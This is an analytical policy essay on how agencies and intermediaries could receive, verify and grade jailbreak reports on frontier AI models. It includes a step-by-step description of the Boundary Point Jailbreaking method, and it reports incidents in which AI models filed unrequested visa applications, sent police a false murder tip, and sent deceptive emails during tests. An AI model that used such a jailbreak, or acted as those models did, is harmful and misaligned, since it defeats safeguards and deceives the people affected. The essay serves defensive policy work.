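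Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a published hacking test could help attackers improve their own systems, but that secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether officials apply the rules consistently. Secrecy also makes reporting harder, because a finder doesn't know which abilities the NSA has already seen in a model and so can't tell whether its own result is new to the agency.

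### What American agencies can do with a jailbreak report

CAISI is the most natural place to send a jailbreak, because its job is to test models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent agency, the standards body NIST, access to major models before and after release, so CAISI staff could check a jailbreak on a product already on sale. CAISI cannot order a developer to fix or withdraw anything, but the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, gave such an order in June.

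The NSA has more technical staff and secret intelligence about what attackers can already do. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that it is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The NSA could also use jailbreaks itself, for instance against a model that a foreign government relies on. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI so that the public can question its decisions.

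CISA can order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems and can warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, but it has no similar authority over AI developers. It is therefore more useful for reports of dangerous capabilities that defenders must prepare for than for reports of safeguard failures that only the developer can fix.

NIST, NSA and CISA all helped write *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which came out in October 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) One of its ten voluntary practices is to notify the government, but the document deals with "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The agencies count an action as instructed even if an attacker prompted it, so most jailbreaks fall outside the guidance because the user is giving the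 model instructions.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force also began receiving incident reports in October. Models that Anthropic was developing had filed 20 visa applications on a State Department website and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. After Anthropic reported the incidents, the Force announced that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The Force's statement did not define an incident, set a penalty or mention reports from outsiders.

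These rules may change after the Super Intelligence Force makes its recommendations, which are due in early 2027. The Force had begun its work by mid-October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

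NIST staff had been working on the same problem since at least May. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes continuously exchanging safety information from formally reporting an incident to a designated authority. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody usually falls under the continuous exchange, which has no deadline and no designated recipient. That may be adequate for a trivial jailbreak, but a universal jailbreak for biological weapons is urgent even before anyone misuses it.

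### Brussels and London

The EU AI Office has the clearest legal powers of any body that receives these reports. Developers must report serious incidents to it, and some other people can submit complaints or reports. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Amazon had reported its finding to the AI Office, officials could have followed a written procedure from first inquiry to withdrawal, though this would almost certainly have taken longer than a day.

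A panel of scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that poses a specific risk across the EU. An independent researcher who has found a serious jailbreak might persuade the panel to send an alert, but can't require it to.

The UK AI Security Institute has no power to block a model. It tests models with developers' consent and finds many jailbreaks itself. In February 2026 it developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which works even if the attacker sees only a model's replies. As CNAS describes it, the attacker starts with a batch of harmful requests that the model refuses and distorts their text at random until some get through. The attacker then tries different wordings of an added attack text, keeps those that let a larger share of requests through, and gradually removes the distortion. By the end, the requests read normally and the attack text works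 on the whole batch.

The institute also found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's documentation that the institute needed hours to develop one for single exchanges and days to extend it to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. US officials could have compared the institute's jailbreak with Amazon's to see whether Amazon had found anything worse.

| Body | Can it test the model? | Can it force a change? | What it takes in |
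|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | If the developer agrees | No | Models for testing; no apparent public channel for jailbreaks |
| NSA | If the developer agrees | No | Models for testing; intelligence on threats |
| CISA | Not its main role | Only in civilian federal agencies' own systems | Software flaws and cyber incidents |
| Gold Eagle | No, it deals with software flaws | No | Software flaws |
| Super Intelligence Force | No testing role announced | It demands fixes but has stated no penalties | Incidents that companies report |
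| EU AI Office | Yes, by law | Yes, including withdrawal | Developers' incidents, some complaints, whistleblowers' reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | No | Models for testing; mostly finds jailbreaks itself |

### How independent the receivers are

CAISSI has recently moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

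Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or tone down CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Officials might also make findings sound worse, since the administration has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic and might welcome bad news about its models. Supporters of the move argue that CAISSI could gain influence and money. Direct contact between the people who tested Fable 5 and those deciding what to do about it would also have helped in June. But testers could give decision-makers frank advice without answering to them.

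CAISSI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Congress began asking why in August, before the reported move but several months after the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. The timing doesn't show whether the White House was responsible for the halt. Outsiders can no longer compare CAISSI's findings with what officials say about them, which was the best available check on political interference.

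The centre is also short of money and stable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. In April its new director lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support. Although the centre tests both OpenAI and Anthropic, more money from Congress would make it less dependent on the computing power and staff that Anthropic has offered.

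Reporting to the Super Intelligence Force is also a problem because two of its leaders hold other government posts. Jay Clayton, who leads it, is Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael, one of its co-chairs, is a Pentagon undersecretary. Anthropic is challenging the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in court, so a report about Anthropic that reached the Force would go to a body led in part by an official of the company's opponent in that case.

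The European bodies that receive reports face these tensions too. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which wants to both build up and regulate a European AI industry, and the UK institute belongs to a ministry that promotes technology. But the AI Act requires the scientists on the EU's panel to be independent of AI developers and to publish declarations of their interests, which a finder can look up before deciding whom to trust.

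A testing body may also cause incidents that it would rather not publicise. During the UK institute's cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It published what happened and began building better controls, which is a reason to trust its reports about other organisations.

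### Designs for an intake system

Several researchers have proposed systems that would give finders a known place to report. The proposals differ mainly in whether the government or a neutral organisation receives the report, and in who judges its severity.

Under the 2024 plan by O'Brien and colleagues, developers and other finders report dual-use capabilities to a government coordinator, which passes the important reports to working groups of agencies that defend against a particular kind of threat, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. This arrangement suits a new hacking ability that many organisations must prepare for. But each group would need specialists who understand both AI and its own field, and most of them would have nothing to do when a finder reports a narrow jailbreak that only the developer can fix.

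In June 2026, CNAS proposed a process for handling jailbreaks. CAISSI and the NSA would receive each report, reproduce the attack and variations on it, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. They would then share the result across the government and match the response to the risk. Responses would range from fixing one jailbreak, to redesigning the safeguards or checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. In June the government effectively began by cutting off access. CNAS also wants the two agencies to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

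This process would have answered most of the technical questions about Amazon's finding. Its cost is harder to judge because CNAS doesn't estimate how many testers it would need, but CAISI's whole budget is $10 million. CNAS would also let the agencies authorise public disclosure. This would give the government much more control than software researchers are used to, since CERT/CC lets finders publish whenever they choose. An agency could use that control to hide a dangerous method or its own mistakes.

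Barton-Cooper and Gleave would put an independent organisation between finders and developers. It would accept reports year-round, check finders' identities, and grade jailbreaks on a standard scale with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. Finders could then publish and collect a reward from a fund that the developers pay for. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

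Under this plan, a developer could not hide a finding from the government or decide its severity alone. But the organisation would depend on developers to pay the rewards and help write the scale, so a developer that disliked a severity grade could threaten to leave. Identity checks would discourage finders who fear retaliation. Notifying governments before the fix is ready would also give intelligence agencies a short time to use a working jailbreak.

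Of these systems, only FLARE-AI, the tool that can send reports to CERT/CC, already exists. It costs little because it reuses forms and institutions that security researchers know, but it doesn't reproduce or grade the problems reported to it. CERT/CC may decline a case, and developers don't have to respond. The Software Engineering Institute, which is behind both CERT/CC and Gold Eagle's platform, would be a sensible place to connect the two systems. Neither the White House nor FLARE-AI's developers have announced a link.

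*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead make reporting mandatory. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to argue in writing that the model did not threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, including a serious jailbreak that had harmed nobody. The developer would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could then investigate and require other developers to improve their security. But Congress would have to pass a law, and developers might write arguments too vague for any finding to clearly weaken.

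### Scoring severity

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic and CNAS both use four axes, but the axes differ slightly.

| What assessors judge | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS |
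|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the output is | Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Unlocks: how harmful the output is and whether people can get it elsewhere |
| How widely the method works | Breadth: how many targets or hacking tasks it works on | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
| How long the model keeps complying | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or a long task as an agent |
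| How much skill and effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Who can get hold of the method | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one expert team to anyone who reads a published prompt |

CNAS lets assessors decide how to weigh its axes, but Anthropic sets a procedure. Assessors score capability gain first, and if it is zero they stop and record CJS-0. Otherwise they add up the four scores and look up the level for that total. They can raise the level, for example if one output is extremely dangerous or nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can never lower it. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

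This procedure scores Anthropic's Log4Shell example differently depending on the date. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, capability gain would be above zero, so assessors would go on to the other axes. The jailbreak would score zero for breadth if it worked only on that flaw, but assessors could still raise the final level because the model had found a new critical flaw in widely used software. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is zero and scoring stops at CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and a beginner could use it.

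Assessors could go wrong by scoring only the demonstration in a report. A finder might demonstrate a new jailbreak on Log4Shell because it is old and safe to discuss. The demonstration would score zero, even though the same method might also make the model find unknown flaws. Assessors should therefore try the method on harder tasks before they score it. The same caution applies to Amazon's finding. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match the examples in the report, so those examples would probably score zero, but officials were worried about what else the method might unlock.

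Adding the scores creates another problem. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each of the four axes. The first might help a single expert team do severe damage, while the second might help many amateurs cause minor trouble. A government would want to respond to them differently, so it should ask for all four scores as well as the level.

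Developers also have an interest in how the scale works. Anthropic and its partners drafted it just after the dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same things. Under the scale, that defence can end the assessment at the first step. But CNAS had already published its axes in June, and it also treats a jailbreak as less serious if people can get the same output elsewhere, so the principle is sound even though it suits Anthropic.

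The developer's influence matters more in applying the scale, because the company chooses which other models to compare and which tasks to try, and judges how much an attacker gains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. Where developers still grade jailbreaks of their own models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and it would have to include these cases in published statistics.

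NIST, NSA and CISA have not settled on their own severity scale. In October they advised companies to set up severity scores for control incidents but left a common score for future work. For jailbreaks, the agencies could adopt Anthropic's axes but choose the comparison models and test tasks themselves, which would give the developer much less room to influence the result.

### Testing the claim on rival models

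Comparing models can show whether a rival model already gives people the dangerous output and whether the jailbreak also gets past the rival's safeguards. To answer both questions, testers need to try the request on the rival model with and without the jailbreak.

| Result on the rival model | What it suggests | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| It gives an equally useful answer to the plain request | Attackers already have this ability | Little reason to restrict one product |
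| It refuses the plain request, but the jailbreak works and the answer is equally useful | Several products share the weakness | Tell every affected developer; restricting one product may just move attackers to another |
| It refuses with and without the jailbreak | The weakness may be limited to one product | Have that developer fix it, and limit access if the output is dangerous enough |
| It complies but can't do the task | The first model has an unusual capability | Treat the jailbreak as more urgent |

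Anthropic's published tests in June mainly checked whether other models could produce what was in Amazon's report. They did less to show whether Amazon's method would get past other companies' safeguards. Andy Jassy had warned the Treasury Secretary about all the leading models, so officials had reason to investigate both questions. If the method had worked on several models, an order against Anthropic alone would have left the others exposed.

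A single refusal doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the model may comply on another attempt or with slightly different wording. CNAS therefore wants testers to try variants of the prompt, and they should repeat each one. They should also date the result, because other companies may soon release equally capable models.

If each developer judges its jailbreaks against what competitors' public models already allow, one company with weak safeguards can make everyone else's failures look less severe. An agency could correct for this by also recording how severe each jailbreak would be if that company fixed its product. That second rating might show that a jailbreak with a low score today is still worth fixing.

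A government tester is better placed than a company to make these comparisons. A developer that tests a jailbreak on a competitor's service may break the terms of use, and it reveals the method to the competitor, which can see the prompts. The developer also has a commercial reason to prefer one result. CAISI could test several companies' models under its agreements with them, and it can download open-weight models without asking permission.

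## How commercial stakes change what finders report

Officials who hear about a jailbreak from a rival or an investor have to decide how far to trust the report. In two stock market cases, the flaws were real, but short sellers greatly exaggerated what the flaws would cost the companies. Short sellers profit from bad news by borrowing a company's shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less after the price falls.

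### St. Jude Medical, 2016

MedSec, a healthcare security firm, examined pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from the major manufacturers. When it had largely finished, it contacted the short seller Muddy Waters, according to a Muddy Waters report that Hedge Fund Alpha reposted. MedSec did not first tell St. Jude Medical, the manufacturer the report was about. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares, and MedSec stood to earn more the further the shares fell, according to The HIPAA Journal's *St. Jude’s Medical Accused of Failing to Address ‘Stunning’ Cybersecurity Flaws*.

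In a report published on 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters said attackers could make St. Jude's implants malfunction or drain their batteries by exploiting Merlin@home, a unit that sends readings from a patient's home to the clinic. The firm called for a recall and saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years (The Security Ledger, *The Big Short*, 2016).

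St. Jude's shares fell more than 8% during the day and closed 5% down, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Muddy Waters Report* (2016). Newmarker's *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report* describes how they lost another 3% on Friday, then recovered that loss after the company replied. By Monday evening they were at $79.45, still 3% below their price before the report, according to Fortune (2016). Abbott Laboratories had already agreed to buy St. Jude for about $85 a share, which probably limited the fall.

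St. Jude said the researchers had tested outdated software. According to Healthcare Dive, it also said a video of a supposed attack showed the pacemaker going into a protective "safe" mode. Robert Graham, an independent security expert, called the report "full of misleading details and outright lies". Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the error messages offered as evidence of a crash could also appear on a healthy device that wasn't connected to a patient.

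St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation. In October Bishop Fox, a security firm the defendants had hired, reported that their statements about the flaws were "by and large, accurate", according to Lincoln Daily News. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped validate the flaws, later wrote in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that he had been unable to describe the work, partly because of the lawsuit.

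One side commissioned the report for a court case, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later backed much of it. The agency first told patients to keep using their devices. In January 2017 it confirmed that an intruder could use the home transmitter to drain an implant's battery or change its pacing, and St. Jude released a fix. The FDA knew of no patients who had been harmed. In an April warning letter, it told Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude, that the company had not properly acted on an outside security assessment from 2014. That August, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States for a software update that clinics could install without surgery.

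MedSec was therefore right that the devices had serious weaknesses, but Muddy Waters was wrong about St. Jude's revenue. The 2014 assessment also somewhat supports MedSec's argument that St. Jude would have ignored a private warning. However, MedSec could have reported the weaknesses to the FDA instead, although the FDA would not have paid for the report.

The way the finding was disclosed may also have put patients at risk. Hemal Nayak, a University of Chicago heart specialist who was MedSec's medical adviser and sat on its board, said in the report that he was telling his patients to unplug their home units. Unplugging a unit protects it from hacking but also stops it from warning a doctor about trouble with the patient's heart or implant.

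The report also focused on one manufacturer, although MedSec had examined several. Mandeep Khera of Arxan Technologies, which sold software protection, guessed that 80% of device makers had similar problems. Khera had a commercial reason to think so, but if the guess was roughly right, investors who sold St. Jude shares to buy a competitor's gained little safety.

### AMD, 2018

CTS Labs, a small Israeli firm, looked for security flaws in hardware and sold the research to short sellers. BloombergQuint (2018) explains that this business depended on giving manufacturers no time to fix the flaws, because the buyers profit when the news comes out. CTS had already briefed journalists when it told the chip maker AMD about 13 flaws, less than 24 hours before publishing them on 13 March 2018. It withheld the technical details so that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws.

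Within hours, the short seller Viceroy Research published 25 pages on the same flaws. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question*, Viceroy valued AMD at $0.00, predicted bankruptcy, and confirmed that it was betting against the shares and planned to increase the bet. Viceroy told CyberScoop that an anonymous source had sent it the research. SearchSecurity found that CTS had shown its report to other researchers a week earlier, so several people could have leaked it. TechPowerUp reported that CTS and Viceroy each denied any financial relationship with the other.

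AMD's shares hardly moved that day, possibly because investors had noticed that the flaws could make a break-in worse but couldn't start one. Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018) pointed out that an attacker mostly had to control a computer already before the flaws were of any use.

CTS had paid another security firm, Trail of Bits, to check its work. SecurityWeek reported that the firm's chief executive, Dan Guido, confirmed that the flaws existed and the attacks worked, but also said that every attack required administrator privileges. Because he stated that limit, his confirmation is more credible, even though CTS had paid for it. More researchers confirmed the flaws over the following days, though SecurityWeek noted that many still thought CTS had exaggerated their severity. A week after publication, AMD accepted that the flaws were real and promised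 fixes. AMD's admission is the best evidence because the company had an interest in denying them.

No American regulator appears to have announced action against CTS or Viceroy over the episode. CTS broke no law by ignoring coordinated disclosure, and investors may generally trade on their own research if they don't deceive anyone.

In both cases, the interested parties were most reliable about what other people could reproduce and least reliable about how serious the flaws were. But two cases can't show how often biased finders are right. People still discuss these two partly because the flaws turned out to be real, and a short seller whose hackers found nothing would have had no report to publish.

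### Regulators that accept interested informants

Some regulators encourage people with a financial stake to report wrongdoing. Since 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid individuals whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Short sellers can qualify, and one of them, Muddy Waters founder Carson Block, reportedly received about $14 million for helping the SEC with a case against Focus Media, a Chinese advertising company.

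The SEC accepts informants such as short sellers because they may spend months going through a company's accounts, which few employees or ordinary shareholders would do. Informants must volunteer their own knowledge or analysis and declare under penalty of perjury that it is true to the best of their knowledge. They are paid only if the SEC wins and collects. Anyone who knowingly lies loses the award and may face prosecution.

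These conditions make a false tip less attractive but don't remove the informant's other incentives. A short seller can still profit from a fall in the share price even if the accusation later proves wrong. The SEC therefore uses its power to demand documents and investigates a tip itself before acting on it.

Antitrust agencies routinely receive complaints from companies about their competitors. The European Commission accepts formal complaints from companies that can show a legitimate interest, such as losing business because of the alleged conduct. Complainants must identify themselves, set out the facts and supply what evidence they have. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the accused company written objections and lets it see the file and reply.

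In 2009 Foundem, a small British price-comparison site, complained that Google was pushing it down the search results in favour of Google's own shopping service. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Foundem had a direct commercial interest in the outcome, but the Commission and the court accepted its central complaint.

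American courts also ask whether a competitor's complaint concerns a harm that antitrust law is meant to prevent. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), a company had taken over several failing bowling alleys and kept them open. Rival alleys sued for the profits they would have made if those alleys had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because antitrust law protects competition, and the rivals had lost those profits because competition continued. An AI company could similarly report a danger when its real complaint is that a competitor's model is selling well.

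Both systems are slow. The Google case took more than seven years to reach a fine, but an agency may have hours to decide about a jailbreak. The agency would have to do the most important part, checking the claim for itself, much faster.

### What theory says about biased reports

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what happens when one person knows the facts and sends a message, and another acts on it without being able to check it. The sender faces no penalty for lying, and both know that the sender wants a somewhat different response from the one the facts justify.

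Suppose a jailbreak's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. An agency wants its response to match the severity, but the rival who found the jailbreak always wants a response one point stronger. If the agency believed exact figures, the rival would report 5 whenever the truth was 4. The agency would realise this and stop believing them.

The rival can still convey some information, but in the most informative stable outcome it can credibly say only whether the severity is below or above 3. The agency then responds at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 1.5 or 6.5. If the severity is 3, the rival wants a response of 4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers the weaker response when the severity is below 3 and the stronger one when it is above 3, so it has no reason to lie.

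A rival with a smaller bias can credibly report more detail. If the rival wanted only a quarter of a point more than the truth justified, it could credibly distinguish four grades of severity. With a bias of 2.5 points or more, the agency would learn nothing from the message.

Reports are vaguer in the direction of the finder's bias. When this rival says "below 3", the agency knows the severity fairly precisely, but "above 3" covers most of the scale. A developer that wants a response one point too weak can credibly say only "below 7" or "above 7", so the agency learns more when the developer admits a flaw is severe than when the developer says a flaw is minor.

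The model leaves out reputation, which gives real finders some reason to be honest if they expect to report again. It also assumes that the agency knows which way the sender leans. Amazon had reasons to lean both ways, so officials could not be sure which way it did.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) considered people who can hide facts but can't fake them. Jailbreak reports are closer to this case, since testers can run the prompt. A decision-maker may need only one source, even a biased one, if they know what kind of facts the source has and assume the worst about anything it leaves out.

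When restaurants may choose whether to display their hygiene ratings, those with five stars do. Customers then assume that the others have four or fewer, so restaurants with four stars display theirs too, and eventually only the worst have a reason to hide their ratings. But if some restaurants have never been inspected, customers can infer much less from a missing rating. Similarly, an agency can't draw a firm conclusion from a developer's silence about a test unless it knows that the developer ran the test.

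A less shrewd decision-maker needs sources that disagree. Competition reveals the truth if, whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, at least one source prefers the right choice and can prove it is right. So the sources must have the relevant facts and be able to prove them, have sufficiently opposed interests, and have time to answer each other before the decision.

The last of these conditions was missing in June 2026. Anthropic had the strongest reason to dispute how severe Amazon's finding was, but by its own account it had too little time to do so properly before the government acted. Calls from other companies would have helped only if some of those companies had a reason to present evidence in Anthropic's favour.

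Competition among informed parties also fails to bring out the truth when they all want the government to make the same mistake. If one jailbreak works on every leading model, all the developers may prefer that the government never hears of it.

### A worked calculation

The more often a finder raises alarms about minor problems, the less each of its alarms should worry officials. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 findings, of which 100 are severe and 900 are minor.

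A neutral finder raises an alarm about 90% of severe findings and 10% of minor ones. A rival of the developer does so for 95% of severe findings and 50% of minor ones. An investor in the developer, who loses money when bad news comes out, does so for 40% of severe findings and 2% of minor ones.

| Finder | Alarms about severe findings | Alarms about minor findings | Chance that a finding is severe after an alarm | Chance that it is severe after silence |
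|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1% |
| Rival | 95 | 450 | 17% | 1% |
| Investor | 40 | 18 | 69% | 6% |

An alarm from the rival is the weakest evidence of a severe problem, because most of its 545 alarms are about minor ones. The investor rarely raises an alarm without good reason, so its alarms are the strongest evidence. But the investor does not report 60 severe findings, compared with 10 for the neutral finder, so officials who rely on investors to warn them will miss most of the dangers.

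Suppose independent testers try to reproduce each finding that the rival reports. They confirm 90% of the severe ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the minor ones. That leaves about 86 severe and 23 minor findings, so a confirmed alarm from the rival has a 79% chance of being severe, which is higher than for an untested alarm from either of the other finders. If the testers can't confirm the alarm, the chance falls to 2%.

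An agency that ignored rivals would lose useful reports, because this rival catches more of the severe findings than the neutral finder does. But to use the rival's reports, the agency has to check 545 alarms instead of 180.

The testers must also do more than repeat the rival's own demonstration. If they used only examples that the rival chose because they looked alarming, they might wrongly confirm half of the minor findings as severe. A confirmed finding would then have only a 28% chance of being severe.

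More reports from similar companies are a poor substitute for a good replication. If five rivals each discovered the same problem independently, their reports would raise the chance that the problem is real to 73%, slightly less than one rival's report and one good replication would. If all five were repeating the same rumour, the chance would stay at 17%.

Amazon has mixed stakes, so it is hard to know which row of the table applies. If officials thought Amazon equally likely to behave like the investor or the rival, an alarm from it would mean a 22% chance of a severe flaw. That is much closer to the rival's figure than the investor's, because a company that behaves like a rival raises far more alarms. A finder's investment in the developer therefore adds little to its credibility if officials think it may be acting as a competitor.

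### When developers test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models themselves behaved than of whether a customer could have got past all the safeguards in the finished product.

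In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models generally did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In a test for invented facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreak tests, but OpenAI found that they matched o3 in one of these tests after it accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader, which a less scrupulous competitor could have ignored.

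OpenAI warned readers against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better. In one set of tests, OpenAI tried hostile prompts on Claude that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's models. This could make Claude look stronger than it was, since people attacking Claude directly might have found other weaknesses. A company's test of a rival's model can therefore be biased for or against the rival without anybody intending it.

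Both companies had agreed to publish, so neither could easily withhold an unwelcome result about itself. OpenAI still used its report to advertise GPT-5, which it had released after the tests, saying the model was better at resisting misuse and less prone to flattery.

These arrangements depend on the goodwill of competitors. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month as the reports, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, but it could have refused that too. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* later reported that the two companies had nearly agreed to further testing. They do not appear to have published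 a second round.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, without running joint tests. The Forum has six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's congressional testimony (Meserole, 2026). All its member companies signed the agreement in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

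The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into models, and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has improved members' safeguards, but it has published no figures on how many warnings members exchanged or how quickly anyone acted on them.

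Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so in June they already had a confidential channel for reporting jailbreaks. Neither company has said whether Amazon used it.

The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. These limits should stop a company from using a competitor's warning in its advertising. But the nine uses don't include telling a government, and the Forum was still exploring how to share information with officials. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a member who learns of a dangerous jailbreak from shared information may report it to an agency.

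The Forum also argues that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. This is plausible, and aviation and cybersecurity programmes often protect voluntary reports for the same reason. But the exemption would also suit the Forum's members, who could all know about a serious weakness while officials did not.

The exchange also leaves out developers who aren't members, so SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese companies would not receive a warning through it even if the jailbreak worked on their models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members.

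### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Telling a rival that a prompt defeats its safeguards doesn't restrict competition, so the legal risk is small. The risk grows if the companies also share their launch plans with each other or agree to hold products back.

This became a public dispute in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him. A lawsuit soon accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

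OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to take their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

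An exemption of that kind would cover warnings about jailbreaks but not a joint slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a slowdown. By "moat-digging," the administration means that established companies want the exemption to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the companies' sincerity.

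Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that the Justice Department could promptly review particular plans and say whether it would object. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies are also updating their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors.

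Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors invoke safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which one of the Chamber's experts cited, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would face a similar legal problem if they agreed to delay their models, but a much smaller one if they only shared technical facts about a jailbreak and each decided separately how to respond.

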